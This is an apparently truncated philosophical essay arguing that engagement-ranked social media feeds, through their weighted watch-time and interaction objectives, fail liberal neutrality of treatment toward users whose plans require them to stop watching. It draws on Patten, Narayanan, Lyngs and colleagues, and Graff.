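# Engagement Maximization as a Hidden View of the Good Life

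## What engagement ranking is and what liberal neutrality asks

Engagement maximization is the practice of ordering online content so that people click, watch, like, comment and share as much as possible. The software that does this is called a recommender system. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) applies the term to the algorithms that select, filter and personalize content on social media, news sites, streaming services and online shops. Companies that run these systems often call them neutral because the same procedure serves every user and responds to what each user does. Critics answer that a system built to collect clicks and viewing time already puts into practice a view of how people should spend their attention. If the critics are right, the ordinary commercial feed, even without any attempt to improve users' tastes, shares a fault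 that many liberals find in governments that promote one way of life over others.

### How a feed is ranked

Engagement here means the clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares that a platform records. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Arvind Narayanan defines it as any score that depends only on the user's moment-to-moment actions, and he explains why companies rely on it so heavily. A company may want advertising revenue, contented users and perhaps some civic good, but it can't use these goals directly to choose which post to show one person at one moment, because nobody can trace a single placement to its effect on loyalty or happiness months later. A click, or the lack of one, is recorded immediately for every post. Engineers therefore knowingly use engagement as a proxy for the larger goals.

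Ranking begins by gathering candidate items. X, formerly Twitter, opens by default on a feed called For You, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. According to the documentation for X's published code (X, 2026), that feed draws on recent posts from accounts the user follows and on posts from the rest of the platform that a model retrieves because they resemble what the user has engaged with before. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted. On a typical platform, this first stage narrows all the available content to a few hundred items.

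A model next estimates, for each remaining item, how likely this user is to take each of a list of actions. X's list has fifteen entries. Liking, replying, reposting, lingering on a post and following its author are among them, and so are blocking, muting and reporting. The estimates rest mostly on past behaviour; in Narayanan's formulation, the model works out how similar users engaged with similar posts. The last step combines the estimates into a single number:

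score = sum over all actions of (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

or, for a user *u*, an item *i* and actions *a*,

score(*u*, *i*) = Σₐ *w*ₐ × P(*a* | *u*, *i*).

The software sorts the items by score, usually with some adjustment afterwards so that one author does not fill the screen. A recommender's ranking objective is the quantity that engineers build it to maximize. When a user has chosen nothing, the system uses a default objective, which on the large platforms is some form of engagement. For example, YouTube's main objective is expected watch time, which is closely related to the weighted sum and counts a video that the user would never click on as zero minutes.

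The ranking is personalized because the probabilities differ from user to user. The company chooses the weights. Facebook's staff set theirs by hand, and X added its working weights to its public code on 13 August 2026, as Antipov reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026).

An invented example shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. A user might see three items: photographs from a friend's wedding, an angry post about the local school board, and a long essay on soil. The model predicts how likely the user is to like each item, comment on it, and read or view it to the end. The probabilities below are much higher than real ones. Narayanan estimates that on most platforms, users engage with fewer than one in a hundred recommended posts. Each of the three score columns gives one action a weight of 10 and the other two a weight of 1.

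| Item | P(like) | P(comment) | P(finish) | Score if likes weigh 10 | Score if comments weigh 10 | Score if finishing weighs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding photographs | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 3.15 | 0.90 | 1.35 |
| Angry post | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Essay on soil | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.22 | 0.68 | 4.10 |

When comments have a weight of 10, the angry post scores (1 × 0.10) + (10 × 0.20) + (1 × 0.20) = 2.30 and ranks first in the feed. If likes have that weight instead, the wedding post ranks first. If finishing has it, the essay ranks first, though it ranks last in the other two cases. The user's habits and the model's predictions about them are the same in all three cases.

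Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking, since doubling every weight doubles every score and leaves the order unchanged. A set of weights is therefore something like a table of exchange rates, in which one comment might count as much as ten likes. These rates decide the order when one item attracts likes and another attracts comments, but an item that beats another on every action stays ahead of it under any positive weights. Weights can also be negative. If the model predicted a 5 percent chance that this user would hide the angry post, and hiding carried a weight of −40, the post's score in the comment-heavy column would fall from 2.30 to 0.30, below both of the others. X gives blocks, mutes and reports negative weights to push down posts that the user would probably dislike.

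### Conceptions of the good, perfectionism and neutrality

A conception of the good is a view of what makes a life, or a way of spending it, worthwhile. One person organizes her life around worship, another around her children, a third around getting very good at chess. Liberal neutrality is the principle that those who govern should not favour some reasonable conceptions of the good over others. Arneson, who rejects the principle, describes its appeal to supporters in *Liberal neutrality on the good* (2003) as an extension of religious tolerance. On this view, a state that doesn't take sides between churches shouldn't take sides between ways of living either.

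The usual rival to neutrality is perfectionism, the view that institutions may promote some ways of living because they are better. According to the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics' *Perfectionism* (2022), perfectionists today generally do not want the state to advance a religion. The standard example of a perfectionist policy in the literature is something like a subsidy for opera.

"Neutral" can mean several things, and how strong the case against engagement ranking looks depends on which meaning a critic has in mind. Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), distinguishes four senses, and one of his examples can illustrate them all. A local authority owns a field on which it has banned team sports. It lifts the ban and lets any group sign up to play whatever it likes. Many residents want softball, and very few want cricket.

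Neutrality of aim forbids policies intended to promote one conception of the good over another. The authority meets this test if it only wants people to use the field, but not if it hopes to make softball more popular.

Neutrality of justification requires that the authority be able to defend the policy without claiming that one conception of the good is better than another. It can argue that residents need somewhere to exercise, but not that softball builds character and cricket wastes the afternoon. A policy that is neutral in aim is often neutral in justification too, and vice versa, but not always. For example, an authority might want softball to spread only because softball leagues pay rent. It aims to promote one pastime, but its reason is money and involves no opinion about the worth of either game.

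Neutrality of effect requires that a policy leave all conceptions of the good equally easy to pursue. The open field fails this test because it gives softball players the place they needed, but cricketers still have no one to play with.

Neutrality of treatment, the sense Patten defends, requires a policy to accommodate rival conceptions of the good equally, even if some then fare better. The sign-up rule meets this requirement because it gives both groups the same rights over the field. A rule that charged cricketers a higher fee would fail, whatever the authority's motive.

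Patten prefers this last sense because the others misclassify some policies. Tests of aim and justification would count a state as neutral even if it established an official church, provided it did so purely to strengthen its own authority and had no opinion on whether the church's teachings were true. Neutrality of effect is too strict. It rules out nearly everything, including basic liberties, because unpopular ways of life lose followers wherever people are free to leave them. Defenders of neutrality generally mention it only to set it aside, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*. Neutrality of treatment also catches cases that the other tests miss. If a state taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15 percent and those used in a rival way of life at 25 percent, Patten counts the policy as non-neutral even if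 legislators meant nothing by the difference and nobody changed their habits because of it.

He treats neutrality as a weighty reason for the state that other weighty reasons can sometimes defeat, not as an absolute bar. He bases it on the idea that people should have a fair opportunity to pursue the conception of the good they actually hold. So a critic who proves a breach has shown that somebody bears an unfair burden, but has not yet settled whether the policy should be dropped.

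The distinction between revealed and reflective preferences matters for feeds in particular. A revealed preference is inferred from what a person does, while a reflective preference is one the person affirms on consideration, and the two may differ. Narayanan imagines a TikTok user who swipes past a doctor's reminder about flu shots because the doctor does not look the part, then lingers over an angry video and later regrets watching it. The user's behaviour suggests a preference for angry videos, but the regret is evidence of a different preference.

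According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), perfectionism rests on an objective account of the good, which holds that some activities are good whether or not anyone desires them, or would desire them under suitable conditions. A feed that tried to serve the regretful user's considered view would not be perfectionist for that reason alone, because its standard would still come from what the user wants, as judged at a calmer moment.

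### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the case against the commercial default runs as follows.

1. An engagement objective ranks uses of attention by a standard of worth.
2. In practice that standard favours compulsive, novel or outrage-driven content.
3. Many users do not share the standard on reflection.
4. Those who set the objective owe users neutrality between conceptions of the good.

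Conclusion: the commercial default already breaches neutrality.

Premise 1 is a claim about what an objective is. The critic must show that the weights express, or at least amount to, a judgment about which uses of attention deserve the top of the screen. Showing that the software puts some items above others is not enough, since a list sorted by date does that too. Premise 2 is empirical. Without it, the critic would have identified a standard but no particular way of life that the standard helps.

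Premise 3 is also empirical. If users, on reflection, were glad to spend their evenings as the feed arranges them, the standard would be their own, and the company would have no rival conceptions of the good life to be neutral between. Some evidence suggests that they are not always glad. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that users did not prefer the political tweets that an engagement-based algorithm selected for them. Premise 4 is moral. Philosophers developed neutrality as a limit on states rather than on social media companies.

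The argument is directed at a liberal who objects to a feed that promotes good journalism or classical music because it imposes somebody's idea of the good life. If the four premises are true, that liberal has no neutral position from which to object, and the same complaint applies to the feed's commercial competitor. The premises do not show that the improving feed is acceptable.

Much depends on which sense of neutrality the conclusion uses. If it concerns effect, it is almost certainly true but hardly worth stating, because nearly every policy breaches neutrality of effect. If it concerns justification, it looks false at first sight, because a company can say that it ranks by engagement because engagement makes money, without claiming that scrolling is a good way to live. On neutrality of aim, the company resembles the authority that promoted softball for the rent, since it sets out to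 increase certain behaviour, whatever its reason. On neutrality of treatment, the weights resemble the two tax rates. A weight of 10 on comments and 1 on finishing makes the feed suit people who like to argue better than people who like to read quietly, even if nobody at the company has thought about either group. The tax comparison seems to me the critic's best argument. Its weak point is that the taxes in Patten's example fall on goods that belong to one way of life, whereas nearly everyone comments on something.

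### The platforms' claim

A simple defence of engagement ranking is that it applies one rule to everyone and gives each user what that user chooses. Narayanan reconstructs two principles behind this defence from leaked Facebook documents and views common among technologists. The first is that the system should be neutral toward all content, except posts that break the rules or come close to it, so the engineers hold no theory about which kinds of post should thrive. The second is that the algorithm knows best, so the same optimization covers jokes, health advice, politics and art. He imagines an engineer rejecting a proposal to favour work-related posts during office hours. The engineer says that it isn't their place to decide, that people may secretly want to goof off at work, and that if they do want the change, the algorithm will discover it unaided. X similarly says that it has removed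 every hand-engineered feature from its own system and left a model to learn what is relevant from each user's history.

The defence is better than its critics tend to allow. It fits one of Patten's strategies for achieving neutrality of treatment, in which the state makes general rules, applies them uniformly and leaves the outcome to what people do. His example is the market, where he accepts that people with unusual tastes may do badly without being treated unfairly. A feed may even improve on the market and on the open field. A lone cricketer cannot organise a game, but a lone enthusiast for restaurants in a small town can get videos about them, because the software finds the few that exist among accounts devoted mostly to other things. Clicking and watching are also about as general as online behaviour can be. Patten holds that a city does not breach neutrality by sending fire engines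 to every building, since people with almost any conception of the good want fire protection. A company can make the same argument for a measure that registers interest in sermons and wrestling alike.

Stray and colleagues point out that any recommender needs some objective, so a designer who gives up engagement must choose something else to optimize. A chronological feed does not avoid this problem, because it also rewards some posters over others. Narayanan, a critic of engagement ranking, concludes that there is no neutral way to design social media. A defender of engagement ranking can reply that if every design favours something, it is better to favour what people demonstrably spend their time on than what a committee, or a user filling in a survey, says they should.

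Neither half of the defence is quite enough as it stands. "One rule for everyone" does not establish neutrality, because a uniform rule can still favour one activity over others. Patten describes a town that spends public money on an expensive lacrosse facility and provides nothing comparable for other pastimes. The facility is open to all, so the town treats all persons alike, but residents who dislike lacrosse can fairly complain that the town has favoured one activity at the expense of people who care about others. Whether a given set of weights is closer to the sign-up sheet or to the lacrosse facility depends on what the weights reward.

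"Each user gets what that user chooses" leaves out the company's part in the ranking. Users choose what to click on, but the company chooses how much a click counts relative to a comment. In the invented example, the user behaved identically in all three columns, yet a different item came first in each. A company might answer that the weights also follow what users do, because it tests ranking changes on samples of users and keeps the changes that bring people back more often. But the company also chose return visits as the test, when it might have asked people whether they were glad of the time they had spent.

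## Whether a metric can carry a view of the good life

A company that keeps the ranking changes that bring people back has chosen a test of success for its feed. According to Premise 1 of the critic's argument, such a test is a judgment of worth. But many measurements involve no such judgment. A bathroom scale can be used to rank people by weight without implying that the heaviest person is the best. The critic therefore has to explain why a measurement such as minutes of viewing becomes a judgment of worth when a company maximizes it.

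### A meeting in search of a metric

Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018) approached the problem through a fictional dialogue in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* It is set at Gamaface, a company whose software advises three billion people around the clock on what to do next. Its chief executive, Sunny, wants a single metric for every service to maximize, and asks three colleagues how the company can tell whether it is giving users what they really want. Sunny also insists that Gamaface remain a neutral platform, with algorithms based only on mathematics and user behaviour.

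Randy, a libertarian, sees nothing wrong with the existing system. He thinks that if people spend every spare second on cat videos, the software should show them more, and that if they tire of cats, they will stop watching. When pressed about addiction, he suggests that, as a check, the software occasionally ask users to rate from 1 to 10 how much they are doing what they most want to do, given their options. It would then maximize both engagement and this rating.

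Harald, a user researcher, replies that people often regret what they wanted at the time. He would have users look back over a timeline of their activities and rate how closely each one matches what their ideal self would do. The company would then try to minimize regret. Nichola, the ethicist, thinks regret is a poor guide because nobody knows how they would have felt about the life they didn't lead. She would draw on other people's wisdom. One of her proposals uses the engagement and regret of similar users with more experience of life. The other lets each user pick a "guru", such as a philosopher or a religion, and measures how well the user's circumstances fit the guru's teaching. Under this second proposal, the software would also work against conditions like loneliness that make almost everyone miserable.

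Three theories of what makes a life go well lie behind the jokes. Hedonists say it is pleasant experience, desire theorists say it is getting what one wants, and objective-list theorists say certain things are good for a person whether or not she wants them. The characters fit these theories only loosely. Randy comes closest to a desire theory based on what people want now, and Harald to one based on what they want after reflection. Nichola leans toward an objective list when she says that close friends, meaningful work and good health belong to any good life, though she softens this by letting users choose their guru. None of the characters is a plain hedonist, who would just ask users how pleasant their evening was.

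Lyngs and colleagues conclude that every metric embodies assumptions about human nature and ultimately about the good life, and that there are few decisive arguments for which metric is best. They don't think this makes all metrics equally valid. They consider equating what people want with clicks or time spent clearly worse than the alternatives.

Their best reason for the conclusion is an example in their introduction, a smoker who is trying and failing to quit. Software that assumes people choose rationally, apart from random slips, will infer from his smoking that he prefers to smoke. Someone else could see the same behavior and think that he really prefers to quit. The two conclusions differ because they rest on different assumptions about which of his conflicting wishes counts, and more data on his smoking won't settle which assumption is right.

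### Profit as the reason for the metric

How widely this reasoning applies depends on what a company uses the metric for. Sunny wants to know what users really want, and anyone who answers with viewing time has to assume that viewing reveals it. A company that counts minutes because they bring in money needs no such assumption. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) divides recommender design into three steps: naming an outcome, finding a metric for it, and using the metric to adjust what people see. At Gamaface the outcome is a good life. On real platforms, according to another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these represent attention they can sell to advertisers. A defender can therefore object that profit is a motive and not a conception of the good, so the dialogue proves nothing about an ordinary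 commercial feed.

The defender is right about the motive, and right that Lyngs and colleagues state their conclusion too broadly. A metric commits a company to a theory of well-being only if the company offers it as a measure of well-being. But the motive explains only why the company chose the metric, not how the metric then affects users. The authority that promoted softball for the rent had no opinion of softball, but it still filled the field with softball games.

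A company that relies on the profit defence cannot also say that it ranks by engagement because engagement shows what people value. Yet companies like to say such things. Lyngs and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg's promise, in January 2018, to make sure that time on Facebook was "time well spent", and his statement that his team felt responsible for users' well-being. A chief executive who says this has taken up Sunny's question and needs to answer it.

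### Whether an aim can fix its own weights

The philosopher Phillips-Brown offers another argument that values enter a ranking. He defines neutrality relative to a system's aim. A search engine that aims at relevance is neutral only if no value other than relevance affects the order of its results. If its operator pushes an exposé down the page to protect a politician, the engine is not neutral. But an engine that aims at both relevance and truth can push false pages down and still be neutral, because truth is part of its aim.

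Phillips-Brown then argues that a search engine cannot be neutral even in this sense. Relevance has several dimensions, including popularity. When one page is more popular and another does better on some other dimension, the aim of showing relevant pages may not determine which should come first. The order then has to depend on something else, perhaps a concern for fairness or the operator's wish to save on computing.

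The searcher's purpose sometimes settles how to weigh the dimensions, but a child who types "hurricanes" out of curiosity has no purpose definite enough to do so. Choosing the weights at random doesn't help either, because someone must first decide what should get an equal chance. Phillips-Brown imagines a newspaper with room to interview one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If the editor draws one name from six, every candidate has the same chance, but a Republican gets the interview two times in three. If the editor draws a party first, then a candidate from that party, the parties have equal chances, but each Democrat has a 1 in 4 chance and each Republican 1 in 8.

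Like relevance, engagement covers different things, such as likes, comments and minutes, which a feed has to trade off. Different measures of engagement can also rank the same videos differently. *Beyond Views* (2017) compared the order of YouTube videos by total views with their order by total watch time, thirty days after upload. The two orders correlated at 0.48 among videos in the top 50 on either measure, but at only 0.08, or almost not at all, among those in the top 500. (Music was an exception, at 0.80 for the top 100.) An engineer told only to maximize engagement would not know which of these videos to promote. Champion (2025), in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, describes a similar gap in systems built to pursue several goals. Optimization can find the Pareto optimal options, where no goal can be advanced further without setting back another, but choosing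 rationally among them requires further values.

Perhaps data could supply the weights. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried this on Twitter with millions of users. They treated the value of a post to a user as a hidden variable, *V*, equal to 1 if the user values the post and 0 otherwise, and they estimated

P(*V* = 1 | everything the user did with the post).

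The model learned how strongly each action counts as evidence of value. A retweet was better evidence than a reply, and a reply better than a click. But the model needs an "anchor", one action whose relation to value the designer fixes beforehand. Milli and colleagues chose Twitter's "See less often" button and assumed that users do not value the posts on which they press it. They also generally assumed that posts picked by the existing algorithm were more valuable, on average, than posts picked at random, which a critic of that algorithm might not accept.

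The paper openly states that the anchor, together with the assumed links between actions, gives "value" its meaning. A designer who anchored the model on the like button would be measuring something slightly different. Data can determine much about the weights, but only after someone has defined what counts as valuing a post.

Phillips-Brown's argument applies to a feed that combines several kinds of engagement and claims to show people what they value, but it applies poorly to a company whose aim is money. Revenue is a single quantity, so the company could in principle find by experiment which weights earn the most, without relying on other values to choose them. A feed ranked purely by watch time also has a single measure. It may be entirely neutral relative to the aim of maximizing minutes, just as a search engine secretly built to serve a political party can be neutral relative to that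 aim. But Phillips-Brown holds that avoiding bias relative to an aim matters only as far as the aim is worth pursuing.

The impossibility of neutrality does not excuse every set of weights. If some outside value must help settle the order, people can still object to the value a company picked. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) make a comparable point about politics in *Position*, arguing that AI systems cannot be truly neutral but can approximate neutrality. A critic of a pure watch-time feed needs an argument about the aim itself.

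### The user who wants to stop

Watch time is a good test because companies rely on it heavily. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) calls predicting watch time "production-critical" for short-video apps such as TikTok, where videos play automatically and clicks are now weak evidence of interest.

Ines and Tomas are two invented users. Ines is at home with a broken leg and wants to spend a long evening watching motor-racing videos, so every extra minute is a gain for her. Tomas wants to watch for twenty minutes and then stop, because he is restoring a boat and has to be up at five. He counts each minute up to the twentieth as a gain and each minute after it as an equal loss. A session of *t* minutes is therefore worth *t* to him up to 20 minutes and 40 − *t* beyond that.

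The company can give each of them one of two feeds. The short feed plays the best videos first and then shows a notice that the best is over. The long feed spaces the best videos out and starts the next one automatically.

| User | Minutes on short feed | Minutes on long feed | Worth to user, short feed | Worth to user, long feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 60 | 90 | 60 | 90 |
| Tomas | 20 | 50 | 20 | −10 |

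A company that maximizes watch time gives both of them the long feed. Ines gets what she wants, but Tomas has a worse evening than if he had never opened the app, and the company records his evening as a 30-minute improvement.

The company in the example predicts Tomas's behaviour perfectly, so the trouble comes from its objective. The objective rises with every minute he watches, while the value of the evening to him peaks at twenty minutes and then falls. At minute 20 the software compares possible next videos with one another. Stopping is not among the candidates, and if an engineer added it, it would score zero minutes and come last. No fact about Tomas could make his departure a success under this objective, because the software uses facts about him only to predict how long he will watch.

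The usual way of training such systems has the same tilt. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) sets out a method that YouTube developed. Engineers train a model to tell watched videos from ignored ones, but they give each watched video a weight equal to its watch time and each ignored video a weight of one. If *p* is the model's resulting estimate that a video belongs in the watched group, then

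expected watch time ≈ *p* / (1 − *p*).

Suppose that users ignore 95 of 100 recommended videos and watch the other five for a total of 20 minutes. The weighted odds are 20/95, or about 0.21, which is close to the true average of 0.20 minutes per recommendation. In training, one ten-minute view counts as much as ten one-minute views. The paper adapts the method to Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app that plays videos without a click, by treating a view as positive only if it lasts longer than about 60 percent of views. If Tomas closed such an app a few seconds into a video because his twenty minutes were up, that view would normally count as a negative example.

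Engineers know that watch time is an imperfect sign of interest, and some have tried to correct for it. *Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation* (2023) treats interest as unobserved and separates the time people spend on videos that interest them from time spent on videos that don't. *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (2024) estimates how long a user would want to watch a video if it were long enough, so that a short video watched to the end is not mistaken for a dull one. These corrections would help Tomas find better videos, but they would not help him stop watching. At minute 35 he may be very interested in the video on his screen, and even a perfect measure of that interest would leave out his wish to be in bed.

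### What personalization leaves uniform

Defenders of engagement ranking can say that a personalized feed favours no content in itself. Randy argues that if 99 percent of people choose cat videos and 1 percent choose poetry, each group should get what it chooses. Nothing in the example of Ines and Tomas depends on content either, since Ines gets motor racing and Tomas could get boats, sermons or string quartets.

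The measure of success stays the same for every user. A personalized watch-time feed may well favor neither boats nor sermons, but it is still designed to show Tomas fifty minutes of whichever he prefers. Randy's system serves a poetry lover badly if she wants to read one poem slowly and then think about it, even though it will find her the poem. In practice, personalization may also favor some kinds of content. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that Twitter's personalized ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to other groups, compared with a chronological feed.

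Watch-time ranking is easier to defend if the company counts minutes over a month instead of one evening. If the long feed annoys Tomas, he may open the app less often, and a monthly count would include that loss. Say he would open the app on 28 evenings with the short feed, for a total of 560 minutes. The long feed keeps him for 50 minutes a session. If it drove him down to 11 evenings, the company would lose minutes and should switch him to the short feed. If he opened the app on 12 evenings, the company would gain 40 minutes over the month, but by his own count the month would be worth −120 instead of 560. Ranking by monthly watch time can therefore protect some users like Tomas, but only when stopping tonight leads to more viewing later.

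His fifty minutes would score differently on the metrics from the Gamaface meeting. Randy's pop-up might appear at minute 35, while he is absorbed, and he might rate his activity 8 out of 10. Harald would ask him to look back later, and he would probably give it a 3. Nichola might consult older boat restorers. His behaviour is the same in each case, so the differences come from ideas about whose judgment counts and when. Stray and colleagues observe that designers can learn some of what people value only from data outside ordinary use of the platform. A wish to have stopped earlier seems to be an example.

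Platforms do collect such data. *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), notes that companies have added surveys and other signals to engagement, though it finds that the resulting values still centre on the individual user's experience. A survey could get Tomas the short feed if it carried enough weight. Suppose the company subtracted *k* points for every minute that he later regretted. The long feed would score 50 − 30*k* and the short feed 20, so the short feed would win only if *k* were greater than 1, meaning that each regretted minute subtracted more points than a watched minute added. With a smaller weight, the survey would lower the long feed's score, but Tomas would still be shown the long feed.

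According to *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), recommenders generally frustrate second-order desires (desires about which of one's own desires to act on) because the behavioural signals they use carry little information about those desires. Brown adds that recommendations can also help people understand themselves by prompting them to question who they are. Tomas might discover through an over-long evening that he cares less about the boat than he thought. A critic who counts every minute past the twentieth as a loss may miss this real benefit, but the watch-time objective would reward the evening whether or not Tomas discovered anything.

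### A standard without a believer

A sceptic may accept all this and still object to the word "view", because a view has to belong to someone. Perhaps nobody at the company thinks that fifty minutes of video makes for a better evening than twenty.

Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, finds a parallel difficulty in the charge that social media manipulates people. Standard accounts of manipulation require the manipulator to have an intention or attitude, and Graff considers whether the company, its employees or the algorithm could have it. Philosophers disagree about whether groups have intentions, and a company's carefully controlled public statements are weak evidence of what it intends. Individual employees might have the intention, but a company may cause a harm that was collectively foreseeable and that no single employee foresaw, in which case each of them can honestly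 deny intending it. The claim that algorithms have intentions is too controversial to support the charge.

It seems at least as doubtful that any of the three candidates holds a conception of the good as that any of them intends people to stay on an app. Believing that staying is good for people takes more than intending that they stay, and an engineer can intend it while believing that staying is bad for them.

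Graff considers a revised account from Pepp and colleagues, which does not require anyone to intend the manipulation. On this account, something manipulates a person only if it behaves as it does partly because that behaviour tends to influence people in a certain way. Graff thinks this is a step in the right direction but worries that nobody can explain why a complex neural network produced a given timeline. He therefore turns to risk, arguing that a platform does something at least presumptively wrong when it predictably puts its users' autonomy at risk and could refrain. He compares it to a housing company whose negligence causes a building to collapse on its tenants, which wrongs them whatever it intended.

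Pepp and colleagues' idea works better for metrics than for single timelines. Outsiders may be unable to explain why one video followed another on Tomas's screen, but engineers publish their reasons for adopting an objective or preferring one model to another. *SWaT* (2024), for example, reports a five-day experiment on a short-video platform with hundreds of millions of daily users. It treats higher total watch time and more videos watched as better, and presents the increase in both as an advantage of the new model. If a company adopts a model for that reason, its feed favours long viewing *because* the feed lengthens viewing. That explanation holds even if everyone involved thinks people should watch less.

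A school that paid its teachers by the number of pages their pupils wrote would be in the same position. Even if no teacher believed that longer essays were better, the school would work against pupils who wrote briefly, and those pupils could describe the standard it was applying.

This reply preserves the critic's argument but makes it less dramatic. The objective contains a standard of success that sorts evenings into better and worse and steers people toward the better ones. The phrase "hidden view of the good life" suggests that somebody is also concealing a conviction, but there is little evidence of one. Premise 1 is true if "a standard of worth" means a standard of success like this, and unproven if it means a belief about worth.

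### Which neutrality the objective breaches

Whether the weaker reading of premise 1 is enough depends on what kind of neutrality is meant. If it is neutrality of effect, the watch-time objective fails because it makes Tomas's way of spending an evening harder to keep up than Ines's. Almost any policy would also fail by this standard.

Neutrality of aim is harder to judge. The company sets out to increase viewing, so on a broad reading it fails, like the authority with its softball. But a cinema also wants people to spend their evenings there, and a baker wants them to eat cake. If promoting one's own product breaches neutrality of aim, nearly all commerce does, and the charge doesn't distinguish feeds from other products. On a stricter reading, a breach requires an intention to advance a particular conception of the good. The company then probably passes, because it needs Tomas to stay whether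 or not he approves of staying.

Whether a company's justification for maximizing engagement is neutral depends on the reason it gives. "It pays" is neutral. "It gives people what they want" is ambiguous. At minute 35, Tomas wants to watch the next video and also wants to have gone to bed, so the company has to say which want it means. If it counts only the want that shows up as viewing, it sides with people who think one should follow the desire of the moment against people who think one should keep to a plan. Reasonable people disagree about that, and their disagreement is partly about how to live.

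Of the tests, the objective most clearly fails neutrality of treatment, and it can fail without anyone holding a particular belief or having a bad motive. The company uses its engineering to support Ines's evening and to work against Tomas's. Its defenders can answer that the same rule applies to both, as with the sign-up sheet for the field. But a player on that sheet who wants a short game can play one and go home, and the authority doesn't employ anyone to keep him on the pitch.

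The example also partly repairs the weak point in the comparison with unequal taxes. Nearly everyone watches videos, just as nearly everyone comments, but Tomas's plan succeeds only when he stops watching. A measure that rises with every minute watched cannot record that success.

Wanting to stop after twenty minutes on a single evening isn't a conception of the good, but Graff's main example suggests how it can be part of one. Alice has decided to spend her free evenings learning French, and her feed repeatedly reaches her in moods in which a night out seems more urgent. Graff says that no single evening matters much to her autonomy, but a pattern of them does, because it displaces a project she made her own. He adds that the platform can predict this kind of harm without knowing anything about her French. Tomas's limit protects his boat in the same way, and other people's limits protect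 prayer, sleep or time with their children.

The unequal treatment is therefore real but fairly narrow. It affects people whose plans require them to stop watching, though less so if they can set a timer and obey it. A watch-time objective may treat two people about equally if both want to watch all evening, even if one watches chess and the other watches sermons.

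## Whether private platforms owe users neutrality

Even if a watch-time feed treats Tomas worse than Ines, he may have no right to complain. A motoring magazine serves people who love cars better than people who don't, and nobody thinks its editor owes the others equal space for their interests. According to premise 4 of the critic's argument, the people who set a feed's objective owe users neutrality between conceptions of the good. The critic therefore has to explain why a social media company has this duty when the magazine doesn't.

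### The magazine defence

The standard objection to premise 4 is that neutrality binds only states. A state makes rules that citizens can hardly escape, enforces them with fines and prison, and acts in the name of everyone, including citizens who reject the way of life it promotes. A publisher does none of this, and readers who dislike its magazine can buy another or go without. The freedom to live by one's own conception of the good also seems to include the freedom to build a business around it. Requiring publishers to be neutral would then reduce the variety that liberals want neutrality to protect.

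American judges have mostly sided with the platforms. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) reports that courts almost uniformly treat content moderation as private editorial policy, and that neither market power nor widespread daily use makes a platform part of the state. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court that platforms make expressive choices when they use their guidelines to decide what feeds display and in what order. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (Brown, 2026) notes that the Court declined to rule on whether companies also speak through their recommendation algorithms. One appeals-court judge has since concluded that TikTok does.

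Brown thinks that even pure engagement ranking could be a form of expression. He imagines a local newspaper editor who tells his staff to publish whatever readers find engaging, because people who work nine to five deserve a good time when they pick up the paper. Brown considers this as much an editorial stance as a preference for articles that enrich the mind. West, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi hold that ranking by predicted engagement is only statistical modelling and expresses nothing. Brown replies that one should ask what a company is trying to predict, and why.

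The example may help companies in court, but it hurts their claim to neutrality. The editor has an opinion about how tired people should spend their evenings, and a company that claims the same freedom on the same grounds has accepted that its feed favours something. *Beyond Social Media Analogues* (2024) describes how the heads of Facebook, Twitter and Google told Congress that their moderation policies were entirely neutral, while their companies claimed a right to editorial discretion in legal challenges to state laws. A company can hold both positions if it means only that it is neutral between political parties, but not if it also claims to be neutral about how people spend their time.

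A legal right to rank by engagement would not settle premise 4, since people can have a legal right to do what they morally should not. Some philosophers argue that platforms have a moral duty of neutrality. Brown quotes Matthew Kramer, who says that Facebook, Twitter and YouTube have become public forums and that whoever controls a public forum must respect freedom of expression there, including the kinds of neutrality it requires. But Kramer's duty is about speech, so YouTube could treat every speaker alike and still keep Tomas watching for thirty minutes after he meant to stop. The critic needs to show that platforms have a duty to users as people with lives to arrange, as well as to speakers.

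### Power inside the relationship

*Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) argues that platforms must meet standards that philosophers have usually applied to states. The "Algorithmic City" is the network of relationships that people conduct through social media, search engines, online shops, dating apps and similar software. Lazar distinguishes two ways of exercising power over these relationships.

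A state mostly uses what Lazar calls extrinsic power. It builds parks and sets speed limits but leaves people to deal with one another directly, and they can still break the law and risk the penalty. Intermediary power belongs to a go-between that carries people's dealings with one another. Lazar compares extrinsic power to the banks of a river and intermediary power to the bonds that hold the water's molecules together. On a social network, a joke reaches a friend only if the company's software passes it on, in a format the company supports and wherever its ranking places the joke in the friend's feed.

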